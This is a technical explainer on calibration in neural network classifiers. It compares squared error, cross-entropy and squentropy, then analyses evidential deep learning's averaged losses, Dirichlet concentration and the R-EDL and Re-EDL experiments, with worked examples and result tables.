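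### Turning raw outputs into probabilities

Raw outputs can be negative or greater than 1, so researchers usually convert them before measuring calibration. The conversion can matter more than the loss. One option is to apply softmax after training, even though the network trained without it. On the 70/30 image, with k = 1, this gives very different answers depending on M:

| Target M for the correct class | Best raw outputs for A and B | Probability of A after softmax | A's output divided by M |
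|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 3.5 and 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 7 and 3 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

All three networks have learned the correct frequencies. Softmax makes the first one look underconfident and the others overconfident, while dividing the outputs by M recovers 0.70 each time. Dividing by M no longer recovers the frequencies when k differs from 1. With k = 15, the best outputs divided by M are 0.97 for A and 0.87 for B, which sum to 1.84 instead of 1.

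With more classes and M = 1, softmax produces severe underconfidence. If a network outputs exactly 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the rest, softmax gives a confidence of e/(e + C − 1) for C classes, which is 0.40 for five classes and 0.03 for a hundred. In *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023), a squared-error network that sorted the titles of research papers into five classes was 84.6% accurate but had an ECE of 46.7%. If its outputs were close to 1 and 0, softmax alone would account for about 44 points of that error.

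Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers*, used a linear conversion instead. For two classes, they coded the labels as 1 and −1 and converted an output f to the probability (f + 1)/2. The best output for the 70/30 image is then 0.4, which converts to 0.70. For K classes, they represented each class k by a vector v of length 1, spacing the vectors as far apart as possible. The network outputs a vector f, and the probability of class k is

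((K − 1) × f·v + 1) / K

where f·v is the dot product of the two vectors. These probabilities always sum to 1, but an individual one can still fall below 0 or rise above 1.

They then proved that, for two classes, the largest error in the converted probability over all inputs shrinks to zero as the training set grows. The theorem covers a very wide network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with a particular strength of weight decay, and assumes that the true probability varies smoothly with the input. For n training examples with d input features, the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(4d − 2)). Halving this bound takes 64 times as much data with two features and about 275 billion times as much with ten, so the theorem offers no practical assurance for photographs with thousands of pixels.

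According to Hu and colleagues, cross-entropy has no such guarantee, because a network with limited logits can't output probabilities close enough to 0 or 1. This is a weak argument for squared error as a cure for overconfidence. A two-class network whose logit gap can't exceed 5 can still output a probability of 0.993, so it is only slightly underconfident on inputs that are certain to belong to one class. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee for both losses, in two-class models trained with a penalty on large weights. The guarantee concerns calibration, which is easier to achieve than recovering the true probability of every input.

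Hu and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They trained standard image networks five times with each loss, choosing the better of two combinations of learning rate and batch size. On CIFAR-10, squared error reduced an 18-layer network's ECE from 2.8% to 1.0%, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 95%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced a 50-layer network's ECE from 9.4% to 6.8%, but accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.9%. The networks trained with cross-entropy were visibly more overconfident.

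### Squentropy

Hui and colleagues combined the two losses into one, which they called squentropy. It keeps softmax and cross-entropy for the correct class and adds the average squared logit of the wrong classes:

squentropy = −ln(p of the true class) + (1/(C − 1)) × Σ over wrong classes of (logit)²

Training with cross-entropy can reduce the loss by raising the correct logit, lowering the wrong ones, or both. The added squared-error term keeps the wrong logits near zero, so only the correct logit can keep growing. The loss on a memorized image still keeps falling as that logit grows, but the confidence may approach 1 more slowly. In three image experiments, the last layer's weights stayed much smaller throughout training than with cross-entropy alone.

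Unlike cross-entropy, squentropy is not a proper scoring rule. On the 70/30 image, A is the wrong class three times in ten and B seven times in ten, so the added term penalizes both logits. If a and b are the logits of A and B, the expected loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p) + 0.3a² + 0.7b²

The expected squentropy loss for this image is lowest at logits a = 0.21 and b = −0.09, where p is 0.57. Even with unlimited data, squentropy would make a network underconfident on this image by 13 percentage points. In practice, that bias may partly cancel the overconfidence from fitting one-hot labels.

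Hui and colleagues tested squentropy on 121 mostly small tabular datasets, using a small fully connected network and averaging five runs. Squentropy was better calibrated than cross-entropy on 83 datasets and more accurate on 94. The average improvements were modest, with ECE falling from 13.0% to 11.6% and accuracy rising from 85.2% to 85.6%. Squared error on raw outputs had the highest average ECE, at 15.7%, but this figure depends on training toward a target of 5 and then converting the outputs to probabilities with softmax.

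The gains were larger on some image datasets. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE was 17.9% with cross-entropy, 12.7% with rescaled squared error and 10.9% with squentropy. Squentropy had the lowest ECE of the three losses on 26 of 32 language, speech and vision tasks. Hui and colleagues conjectured that corrections such as temperature scaling would further improve its calibration.

### What remains after temperature scaling

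For squared error on softmax probabilities, there is a direct test. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained networks with each loss on 11 combinations of dataset and architecture. They measured ECE with 15 bins, before and after temperature scaling. They chose each temperature to minimize ECE on a validation set, where the usual method minimizes cross-entropy. Here are six of the pairs, with the average over all 11:

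| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy, before | Squared error, before | Cross-entropy, after | Squared error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 21.0% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.4% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Newsgroup posts, convolutional network | 17.9% | 13.6% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
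| Movie reviews, Tree-LSTM | 7.4% | 9.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Average of all 11 pairs | 11.8% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 2.6% |

Before temperature scaling, squared error had the lower ECE on 10 of the 11 pairs and cut the average by more than half. The fitted temperatures show that much of this improvement was a reduction in overconfidence. On the CIFAR datasets, the cross-entropy networks needed temperatures between 2.1 and 2.8, while the squared-error networks needed 1.0 to 1.2.

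After scaling, the averages were almost equal, and cross-entropy had the lower ECE on seven pairs. Squared error kept an advantage in some cases, as the DenseNet and Tiny-ImageNet results show, but not consistently. It also gave a higher error rate on eight pairs. The rate rose from 22.7% to 25.1% for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and from 49.8% to 53.2% on Tiny-ImageNet.

An engineer who can set aside validation data therefore has little reason to switch to squared error on softmax probabilities to improve calibration. The case for switching should be stronger when there are too few labeled images to spare any for fitting a temperature. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, tested both losses in that situation by training a ResNet-50 on only 2,000 or 5,000 images from each of three datasets. They averaged five runs and applied no temperature scaling.

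| Dataset | Training images | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 15.1% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 28.3% | 27.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 5,000 | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 2,000 | 32.9% | 32.6% |

Squared error did better than cross-entropy in every row, but by less than one percentage point, and both losses left the networks badly overconfident. The training method may partly explain why these results differ from those of 2020. Zhan and colleagues trained on blends of two images, with labels blended to match, which already discourages certainty under cross-entropy and so leaves less for squared error to correct.

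## Averaging the squared error over a predicted distribution

Every loss so far has scored a single predictive distribution, which doesn't show how much evidence the prediction is based on. A network may output (0.5, 0.5) for an X-ray either because it learned from thousands of similar scans that half of them show disease, or because it was never trained on anything like this scan.

Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains a network to output a probability distribution over predictive distributions, which is meant to be wide when the network has little evidence and narrow when it has a lot. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, used the squared error averaged over this distribution as the training loss. The average equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the distribution's variance, so training lowers both. Chen,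 Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that the variance term makes overconfidence worse. They are partly right, but the term mostly narrows the predicted distribution, which makes the network more certain about the class probabilities without necessarily moving them closer to 0 or 1.

### The Dirichlet distribution and evidence

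EDL uses the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α per class. Its density at a predictive distribution p is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × p₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

The sum of the parameters is the concentration, S. The mean m is itself a predictive distribution, with entries m_k = α_k/S, and the variance of the probability of class k is

m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1)

Multiplying every parameter by the same number leaves the mean alone and changes only the spread, as these two-class examples show:

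| Parameters for A and B | S | Mean for A | Standard deviation | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 7 and 3 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 70 and 30 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 700 and 300 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

To get the parameters from a network, Sensoy and colleagues replace softmax with a function that cannot output negative numbers. They treat each output as the evidence for a class and add 1 to it:

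α_k = evidence for class k + 1

With no evidence, every parameter is 1 and all predictive distributions are equally likely. Vacuity, the last column of the table, is the number of classes divided by S. It equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls toward 0 as evidence accumulates. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, evidence of 40 for the first class and none for the others gives S = 50, a mean probability of 41/50 = 0.82 for the first class and a vacuity of 0.2.

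The added 1s matter more when there are many classes. Chen and colleagues point out that with 100 classes, evidence of 100 for one class and none for the other 99 gives that class a mean probability of only 101/200, or about 0.5.

An EDL network uses the mean m as its prediction, so its confidence is the largest entry of m. Calibration and overconfidence therefore depend only on m. The concentration affects a separate output, the vacuity, which is supposed to show how well founded the prediction is.

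### The averaged loss and its two parts

The average squared distance between a random quantity and a fixed value is the squared distance from its mean plus its variance. Applied to one class, this gives

average of (y_k − p_k)² = (y_k − m_k)² + m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1)

Adding up the classes, and writing ‖m‖² for the sum of the squared entries of m, gives the whole loss:

averaged loss = ‖y − m‖² + (1 − ‖m‖²)/(S + 1)

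The first part, the error term, is the Brier score of the mean. The second is the variance term. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two parts from a different starting point and calls the first predictive bias.

If the parameters are 3 for A and 1 for B, then m is (0.75, 0.25) and S is 4. When the label is A, the error term is 0.125 and the variance term is 0.375/5 = 0.075, for a total of 0.2. When the label is B, the error term is 1.125 and the variance term is still 0.075, because it doesn't depend on the label.

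Sensoy and colleagues proved three propositions in support of this loss. The first is that when every parameter is at least 1, each class's variance term is smaller than its error term, which they interpret as putting accuracy ahead of low variance. The other two concern only the error term, which falls when the network adds evidence for the correct class and when it removes evidence from the wrong class that has the most.

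The first proposition compares the sizes of the two terms, but training depends on their gradients. A small term can still have a gradient that moves the mean, so the proposition doesn't show whether the variance term causes overconfidence.

### A proper score mixed with an improper one

Rearranging the formula makes the effect on the mean easier to see. Since y is one-hot, the Brier score of the mean expands to

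‖y − m‖² = 1 − 2m_y + ‖m‖²

where m_y is the mean probability of the true class. Solving this for ‖m‖² and substituting it into the variance term gives

averaged loss = S/(S + 1) × ‖y − m‖² + 1/(S + 1) × 2(1 − m_y)

The averaged loss is thus a weighted average of the Brier score, which is strictly proper, and 2(1 − m_y), which is the linear score turned into a loss. The linear term has a weight of 20% at S = 4, 9% at S = 10 and 1% at S = 100.

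The linear score is improper. On the 70/30 image, its expected loss is lowest when the prediction is certain of A, because each 0.01 of probability moved from B to A lowers the loss by the same 0.008 until B's probability reaches zero. Under the Brier score, each successive move lowers the expected loss by less, and moves that take A's probability above 0.7 raise it.

With any number of classes, the linear score is lowest when all the probability goes to the most frequent class, so it would reward a network for reporting certainty about a class that is right 51% of the time. In the averaged loss, the Brier score counteracts this push toward certainty, and S determines how strong the push is.

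### The 70/30 image

None of these papers works through the 70/30 image, so the numbers here are a direct calculation from the formula. Let m now stand for the mean probability of A. The expected Brier score is 0.42 + 2(m − 0.7)², and the expected linear score is 1.4 − 0.8m. The expected averaged loss is therefore

[ S × (0.42 + 2(m − 0.7)²) + 1.4 − 0.8m ] / (S + 1)

For a fixed S, the slope is zero when 4S(m − 0.7) = 0.8, which gives

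best mean = 0.70 + 0.20/S

| S | Best parameters for A and B | Best mean for A | Error term | Variance term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 7.2 and 2.8 | 0.72 | 0.421 | 0.037 | 0.457 |
| 100 | 70.2 and 29.8 | 0.702 | 0.420 | 0.004 | 0.424 |
| No limit | no finite values | 0.70 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.420 |

At a fixed concentration, the variance term causes overconfidence of 5 percentage points at S = 4 and 2 points at S = 10. Five points is the most it can cause on this image in EDL, because B's parameter is at least 1 and the mean for A therefore can't exceed 1 − 1/S. Below S = 4 that ceiling is under 0.75, and at S = 3 it is 0.67, which is underconfident.

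The shift also shrinks as training proceeds. For any mean that isn't one-hot, a larger S lowers the variance term and leaves the error term unchanged. A network that can set S freely can therefore keep lowering its loss by raising S, and as S rises, the best mean moves back toward 0.70.

For K classes with true frequencies q_k, the same calculation gives a best mean of

q_k + (q_k − 1/K)/S

as long as the parameters this requires are all allowed. Classes that are more frequent than average gain a little, and the rest lose a little. If one of ten classes has a frequency of 0.7 and the other nine share the remainder equally, the largest overconfidence that EDL's minimum parameters permit is about 2 points, at S = 32.

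The opposite extreme is S = 0, which lies outside EDL because its S is never less than the number of classes. When all the parameters of a Dirichlet are close to zero, nearly every predictive distribution drawn from it is almost one-hot. In the limit S = 0, each draw puts all its probability on one class, which is A with probability m and B otherwise. The squared distance between the draw and the label is 0 if they match and 2 if they don't.

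With m = 0.70, the answer and the label disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the expected loss is 0.84. With m = 1, they disagree only when the label is B, and the expected loss is 0.60. Certainty gives the lower loss because the average depends only on the linear score. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) describe the same effect for a loss that counts errors. A model scored by its average number of errors over randomly drawn answers does best by putting all its probability on the most likely class, even when its original probabilities were right. Expected-reward training of language models also averages a score over randomly drawn answers.

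### Certainty about a probability and certainty about a class

When the variance reaches zero, the Dirichlet becomes a point mass, with all its probability on a single predictive distribution. Chen and colleagues argue that the variance term therefore keeps pushing the evidence for the correct class toward infinity, and that this worsens overconfidence.

However, a point mass can be anywhere. If it is at (0.7, 0.3), the network's confidence on the 70/30 image is 0.70 and its prediction is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated there. If it is at (1, 0), the confidence is 1 and the network is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The variance is zero in both cases, but only the second network is overconfident in the usual sense, because it is certain that the image is an A, whereas the first is certain only about the frequency of A.

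Moving the mean toward a one-hot output and raising S both reduce the variance term, but they affect the expected error term differently. With parameters 7 and 3, the variance term is 0.42/11 = 0.038. Moving the mean for A from 0.70 to 0.88, with S still at 10, would halve the variance term, a reduction of 0.019, but add 0.065 to the expected error term. Raising S from 10 to 21 also halves the variance term and adds nothing to the expected error term. Over many copies of the image, the variance term can therefore concentrate the Dirichlet at a point without moving its mean to a one-hot output.

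Chen and colleagues' argument is stronger when an image appears only once in the training data, labeled A, and the network is large enough to memorize it. Suppose all the evidence goes to A and B's parameter stays at 1. The mean for A is then 1 − 1/S, so more evidence both narrows the distribution and raises confidence.

| S | Mean for A | Error term | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
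| 10 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |

Both terms keep falling as S grows, so the error term alone pushes the evidence for A toward infinity. Ordinary squared error is also minimized there. The variance term makes the slope steeper, by a factor that rises from 1.1 at S = 2 toward 2 for large S. If training moved the evidence directly, doubling the slope would leave S only about 19% higher after the same number of steps, because the slope falls so quickly as S grows. Raising S from 100 to 119 changes the confidence from 0.990 to 0.992.

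In a deep network, training changes weights that many images share, so this calculation can't show how large the effect is there. It does suggest that the variance term speeds up overconfidence that one-hot labels would produce even without that term.

Chen and colleagues' second objection is harder to answer. As the variance approaches zero, the Dirichlet reduces to a single predictive distribution, and the network loses the ability EDL was meant to give it. If vacuity is near zero on every training image, it cannot be used to tell which predictions rest on plenty of data.

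### Why the best distribution is a point

Bengs and colleagues proved in 2022 that this collapse is inherent in averaged losses. They considered the simplest case, in which a model receives the same input repeatedly with different labels, like repeated tosses of a coin. They required first that, as labels accumulate, the uncertainty of the distribution that minimizes the training loss never rise on average and fall at some point. Second, with unlimited labels, the distribution should converge to the true probabilities.

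Averaging a convex loss, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl, fails the first requirement. The distribution with the lowest training loss is a point mass whether the model has seen one label or a million, so it has no uncertainty for more labels to reduce. The theorem covers every kind of distribution over predictive distributions, not only Dirichlets.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function over a set of points is at least as large as the function at their average. It takes three steps:

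- Take any predicted distribution, and let m be its mean. By Jensen's inequality, its averaged loss on each label is at least the ordinary loss at m.
- A point mass at m has no spread to average over, so its averaged loss is exactly the ordinary loss at m.
- Replacing the predicted distribution with this point mass therefore never raises the loss on any label, and so never raises the training loss.

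Replacing the predicted distribution with a point mass at its mean reduces the average squared error by exactly the variance term, which is positive for any distribution with some spread. Choosing where to put the point is then an ordinary training problem with the Brier score, which is minimized at the observed frequency. A Dirichlet can approach a point mass but never become one, so no best Dirichlet exists, and the loss keeps falling as S grows.

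Bayesian updating gives a sensible answer. It starts from a flat Dirichlet distribution, with parameters 1 and 1, and adds 1 to a class's parameter each time that class's label appears.

| Labels seen | Bayesian parameters for A and B | Bayesian mean and standard deviation | Minimizer of the averaged squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A | 2 and 1 | 0.67, 0.24 | point at 1.00 |
| 7 A, 3 B | 8 and 4 | 0.67, 0.13 | point at 0.70 |
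| 700 A, 300 B | 701 and 301 | 0.70, 0.014 | point at 0.70 |

The Bayesian distribution narrows as the labels accumulate. The distribution that minimizes the averaged loss has zero spread in every row, so its vacuity can't measure how much data the model has seen. It puts all its mass on a one-hot distribution only in the first row, where the single label is one-hot. The first row corresponds to a network that memorizes its training images.

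The shape of the loss determines the point where the predicted distribution concentrates. Bengs and colleagues note that a concave loss, which curves downward, puts this point at 0 or 1, depending on which label is more common, even if the model has seen both labels and a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is therefore impossible. The linear score is between convex and concave. Its average over the distribution equals its value at the mean, so it doesn't penalize spread, but it still pushes the mean to 0 or 1.

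### Adding a penalty on concentration

One fix is to add a penalty that grows as the predicted distribution moves away from the flat one. The loss then has its minimum at a finite spread, but that spread depends on the penalty's weight. Bengs and colleagues proved that if the weight is too large, the distribution does not converge to the true probabilities, even with unlimited labels.

They also ran simulations with squared error, using mixtures of two Dirichlets and measuring the spread of the best mixture by its entropy. On their scale, 0 was a point mass and 9.97 was the flat distribution. With no penalty, or with a penalty weight of 0.00001, the entropy was 0 at every sample size from 10 to 100,000. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, it was 4.9 with a weight of 0.1 and 8.2 with a weight of 10, and there was no reason in the data to prefer either result.

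Sensoy and colleagues' loss includes a penalty, but only on evidence for wrong classes. Tang and colleagues object that this lets the evidence for the correct class grow without limit, and they penalize the evidence for every class instead. Their version keeps S finite, but the resulting confidence and vacuity depend on the penalty weight. In the earlier example of a single image labeled A, with all the evidence on A, a weight of 0.1 gives the lowest loss when A's parameter is about 7.3, where the confidence is 0.88 and the vacuity is 0.24. With a weight of 0.01, the best parameter is about 26.5, the confidence is 0.96 and the vacuity is 0.07. Choosing the weight on validation data may still give useful numbers, but they can't be read as the amount of evidence in the training set.

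### Averaged cross-entropy

Sensoy and colleagues also tried averaging cross-entropy over the Dirichlet. The result is

averaged cross-entropy = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y)

where α_y is the parameter of the true class and ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function that is close to the logarithm for large inputs. When the parameters are whole numbers, the difference is a short sum:

1/α_y + 1/(α_y + 1) + … + 1/(S − 1)

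With parameters of 3 and 1, the averaged cross-entropy is 1/3, or 0.333, for label A and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.833, for label B. Ordinary cross-entropy at the mean is 0.288 for A and 1.386 for B. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between averaged and ordinary cross-entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/S, as long as the mean probability of the true class stays away from zero. They prove a similar result for smooth losses such as squared error. At high concentrations, both averaged losses are therefore nearly the same as the ordinary losses applied to the mean.

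Cross-entropy is convex, so the point-mass theorem applies to it as well. On the 70/30 image, the expected loss again falls as S grows, from 0.748 at S = 4 to 0.663 at S = 10 and 0.611 in the limit. The best mean again approaches 0.70, but from below rather than from above. It is 0.66 at S = 4 and 0.68 at S = 10, or roughly 0.20/(S + 1) below the true frequency. Cross-entropy rises steeply as the probability of the true class approaches zero, so draws that give B very little probability add heavily to the expected loss, and a mean closer to 0.5 makes them rarer.

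Averaged cross-entropy thus leaves the network slightly underconfident about this image while concentrating the Dirichlet distribution toward a single point. A loss can collapse the variance without making the mean overconfident, or the reverse.

Sensoy and colleagues chose averaged squared error because, in their trials, averaged cross-entropy produced excessive evidence and trained less stably. They left the explanation to future work. A likely one is that averaged cross-entropy has a steeper slope on a memorized image. If there are two classes and all the evidence goes to the correct one, averaged cross-entropy is 1/(S − 1). At S = 100 its slope is 13 times as steep as that of averaged squared error, variance term included. Ordinary cross-entropy differs from ordinary squared error in the same way.

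### Whether another loss could do better

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could make a model correctly report its uncertainty about the probabilities. They extended the idea of a proper scoring rule by one level. In their setup, a model's belief about the true probabilities is a distribution Q, and the label is drawn from a predictive distribution that is itself drawn from Q. A loss is proper at this second level if no report has a lower expected loss than Q, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

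Their theorem for classification states that a loss is not proper in this sense if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the loss is almost continuous and, for each label, ranks predictions only by the mean probability they give that label. The second is that the loss sometimes favors a prediction with a lower mean probability for the true class, for example because it heavily penalizes concentration, and also treats the classes evenly in a certain sense. The two conditions don't cover every possible loss, and Bengs and colleagues conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable one.

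For strictly proper losses, a shorter argument needs no conditions. Compare two beliefs about the smudged image:

- The true probability of A is exactly 0.7.
- There is a 70% chance that the image is always labeled A and a 30% chance that it is always labeled B.

The beliefs are very different, but both give a 70% chance that the next label is A. Any report the model makes therefore has the same expected loss on that label under either belief. A report that is best under one belief is also best under the other, so no loss can make reporting the belief the model holds the only best choice in both cases.

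The theorem's claim about the first condition appears too strong. With two classes, the Brier score of the mean meets the condition but is still proper at the second level, meaning a model can't lower its expected score by reporting anything other than its belief. It isn't strictly proper, because every other belief with the same mean gets the same score. The practical conclusion still holds, since a loss that scores only the mean is the same for every spread the model could report around that mean.

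Two labels for the same image would help to separate the beliefs. Under the first belief the labels would disagree 42% of the time, and under the second they would never disagree. But most training sets have only one label per image. Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to scoring a distribution over probabilities against only a label. They argue that learning such a distribution has to be Bayesian, starting from a distribution chosen before any data arrive, and that this choice will influence how much uncertainty there is in the model's output.

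## Removing the variance term from evidential deep learning

In theory, the variance term adds at most 5 percentage points of overconfidence to the 70/30 image and mainly narrows the predicted Dirichlet distribution, but only an experiment can show its effect in a trained network. In *R-EDL*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) trained evidential networks without the term, and Chen and colleagues repeated the test on more datasets in a follow-up. Chen and coauthors argue in both papers that the term worsens overconfidence because it rewards extra evidence for the labeled class throughout training.

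### Three changes to the method

Both papers make other changes to EDL besides removing the variance term. R-EDL, the method in the first paper, makes two changes in total, and Re-EDL, the method in the follow-up, makes three.

**The prior weight.** EDL adds 1 to the evidence for every class. R-EDL and Re-EDL add a tunable number λ instead:

α_k = evidence for class k + λ

Subjective logic, the theory of uncertain opinions on which EDL is based, doesn't specify a value for λ. The choice matters most when there are many classes. In the earlier 100-class example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the leading class's probability from about 0.5 to 0.91.

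**The variance term.** Both methods train on the error term alone, which is the Brier score of the mean prediction.

Sensoy and colleagues penalize evidence for the wrong classes. Their penalty replaces the correct class's parameter with 1, then uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the resulting Dirichlet distribution differs from the flat one. R-EDL keeps this penalty and Re-EDL drops it.

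The first two changes interact because removing the variance term helps a network more when its prior weight λ is small, at least while its concentration is low. On the 70/30 image, EDL limits the harm from the variance term because B's parameter can't fall below 1. With a general λ, the term can cause overconfidence of at most 0.06/(0.2 + λ) at a fixed concentration. This maximum is 5 percentage points at λ = 1 and 20 at λ = 0.1, where the worst case has parameters of 0.9 and 0.1.

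### How the test worked

Chen and colleagues trained VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They then mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with images from one of six other datasets: house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-100, German traffic signs, faces, scenes (Places365) or food. They ranked the mixed images by vacuity, from most evidence to least, and scored the ranking by area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with CIFAR-10 images as the class to detect and 100 as the maximum.

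AUPR depends on the size of the OOD set, so the six scores aren't directly comparable. With 10,000 familiar test images, random ranking would score 50 against the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100 but only about 22 against the 36,000 scenes. Plain EDL detected scenes better than faces by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the two sets (85 on scenes, 73 on faces). Faces look easier by AUPR, with 89 on faces and 70 on scenes.

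They trained every combination of the three settings five times. That gives four comparisons in which only the variance term differs:

| Other settings | Mean AUPR with the variance term | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior weight, KL penalty | 82.32 | 82.36 | +0.04 |
| Tuned prior weight, KL penalty | 83.75 | 83.73 | −0.02 |
| Original prior weight, no KL penalty | 84.50 | 85.12 | +0.62 |
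| Tuned prior weight, no KL penalty | 84.48 | 85.46 | +0.98 |

Removing the variance term had no measurable effect with the KL penalty in place, and may have helped a little without it. The gain averaged 0.4 points over the four comparisons, compared with 0.8 for tuning the prior weight and 1.9 for dropping the penalty.

The standard deviations beside these means range from 0.8 to 1.8. Each is the average of the standard deviations on the six datasets, which is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the six-dataset mean across runs. At that limit, the largest gain, 0.98 points, is about one standard error, roughly the difference that chance alone would typically produce between two five-run averages. If the six datasets varied independently, the gain would be about two standard errors. The result is therefore suggestive at best, especially since it is the largest of four gains. The gain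 from dropping only the KL penalty, 2.18 points, is between three and six standard errors.

The gains are also uneven across datasets. This table shows the change in AUPR from removing the variance term:

| OOD dataset | Original weight, penalty | Tuned weight, penalty | Original weight, no penalty | Tuned weight, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | +1.98 | +0.23 | +0.88 | +2.64 |
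| CIFAR-100 | −0.23 | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.14 |
| Traffic signs | −0.13 | −0.43 | +0.59 | +2.54 |
| Faces | −0.86 | +0.48 | +1.83 | +0.64 |
| Scenes | −0.67 | +0.29 | −1.75 | −1.44 |
| Food | +0.15 | −0.77 | +2.00 | +1.61 |

Only the house numbers improved in all four comparisons. CIFAR-100, whose images look most like the training data, barely moved.

### The earlier and larger estimate

The first paper reported a much bigger effect. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, which used house numbers and CIFAR-100 as OOD datasets, removing the variance term from EDL raised AUPR on the house numbers from 79.12 to 83.24. In the follow-up, the same change raised it less than half as much, from 82.32 to 84.30.

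The difference comes mostly from the first paper's EDL baseline, which was poorly trained. It classified only 83.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for the version without the variance term. When Chen and colleagues retrained the main baselines under consistent settings for the follow-up, plain EDL also reached 88.5%.

A second comparison in the first paper avoids that baseline. Adding the variance term back to the full R-EDL method lowered AUPR from 85.00 to 84.04 on the house numbers and from 87.73 to 87.59 on CIFAR-100. Neither drop is conclusive, because the standard deviations were up to 1.7 on the house numbers and 0.4 on CIFAR-100.

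The clearest result in favor of removal comes from a different task. Each trial used ten classes drawn at random from a collection of small photographs, with five training images per class, and trained a single layer on top of a network pretrained to extract features. The OOD images were photographs of birds. Restoring the variance term lowered AUPR from 83.37 to 82.25 and accuracy from 70.5% to 70.0%. These figures are averages over 10,000 trials, with a reported margin of about 0.1, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

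These trials modified I-EDL, a 2023 variant of EDL that adds a term based on Fisher information, which here measures how much information the class probabilities carry about the Dirichlet's parameters. The trials therefore show that the variance term can do some harm when training images are scarce, but in a somewhat different loss from that of plain EDL.

### The penalty on evidence for wrong classes

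Dropping the KL penalty had a larger and more reliable effect, and it also changed how much evidence the networks reported. These are averages over test images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

| Method | Evidence for the correct class | Evidence for wrong classes | Correct class's share | Evidence on OOD images | Mean AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 283 | 1.7 | 99.4% | 29 | 82.3 |
| EDL without the penalty | 1,123 | 49 | 95.8% | 471 | 84.5 |
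| Re-EDL with the penalty restored | 70 | 0.6 | 99.1% | 9.5 | 83.7 |
| Re-EDL | 830 | 32 | 96.3% | 302 | 85.5 |

The penalty applies to every training image and is lowest when the wrong classes have no evidence, though Sensoy and colleagues intended it to shrink the evidence on images that the network can't classify correctly. Chen and colleagues object that some evidence for a wrong class is often reasonable. For example, a badly written 3 that looks like an 8 should produce some evidence for 8.

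Suppressing that evidence also makes vacuity redundant. If all the evidence is on one of K classes, and every other parameter is 1, the confidence is 1 − (K − 1)/S. Confidence and vacuity then both depend only on S, so they rank all images identically. This nearly happened in plain EDL, where ranking by confidence gave an AUPR of 82.30 on the house numbers and ranking by vacuity gave 82.32. In Re-EDL the figures were 87.84 and 89.94, so vacuity added information beyond confidence.

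The correct class's share of the evidence is one average divided by another, so images with a lot of evidence dominate it. Its rise from about 96% to over 99% therefore can't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that overconfidence increased greatly. Suppose one image has evidence of 1,000, all for the correct class, and another has no evidence for any class. Their combined share is 100%, although in a ten-class network the second image has a confidence of only 0.1.

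The last two columns of the table also show that the amount of evidence means little on its own. Without the penalty, an OOD image received 471 units of evidence on average, and an image with that much has a vacuity of 10/481, or about 0.02. Taken literally, such a low vacuity would mean that the network had ample grounds for classifying a traffic sign as an animal or a vehicle. Detection still improved because AUPR depends only on how the images are ranked.

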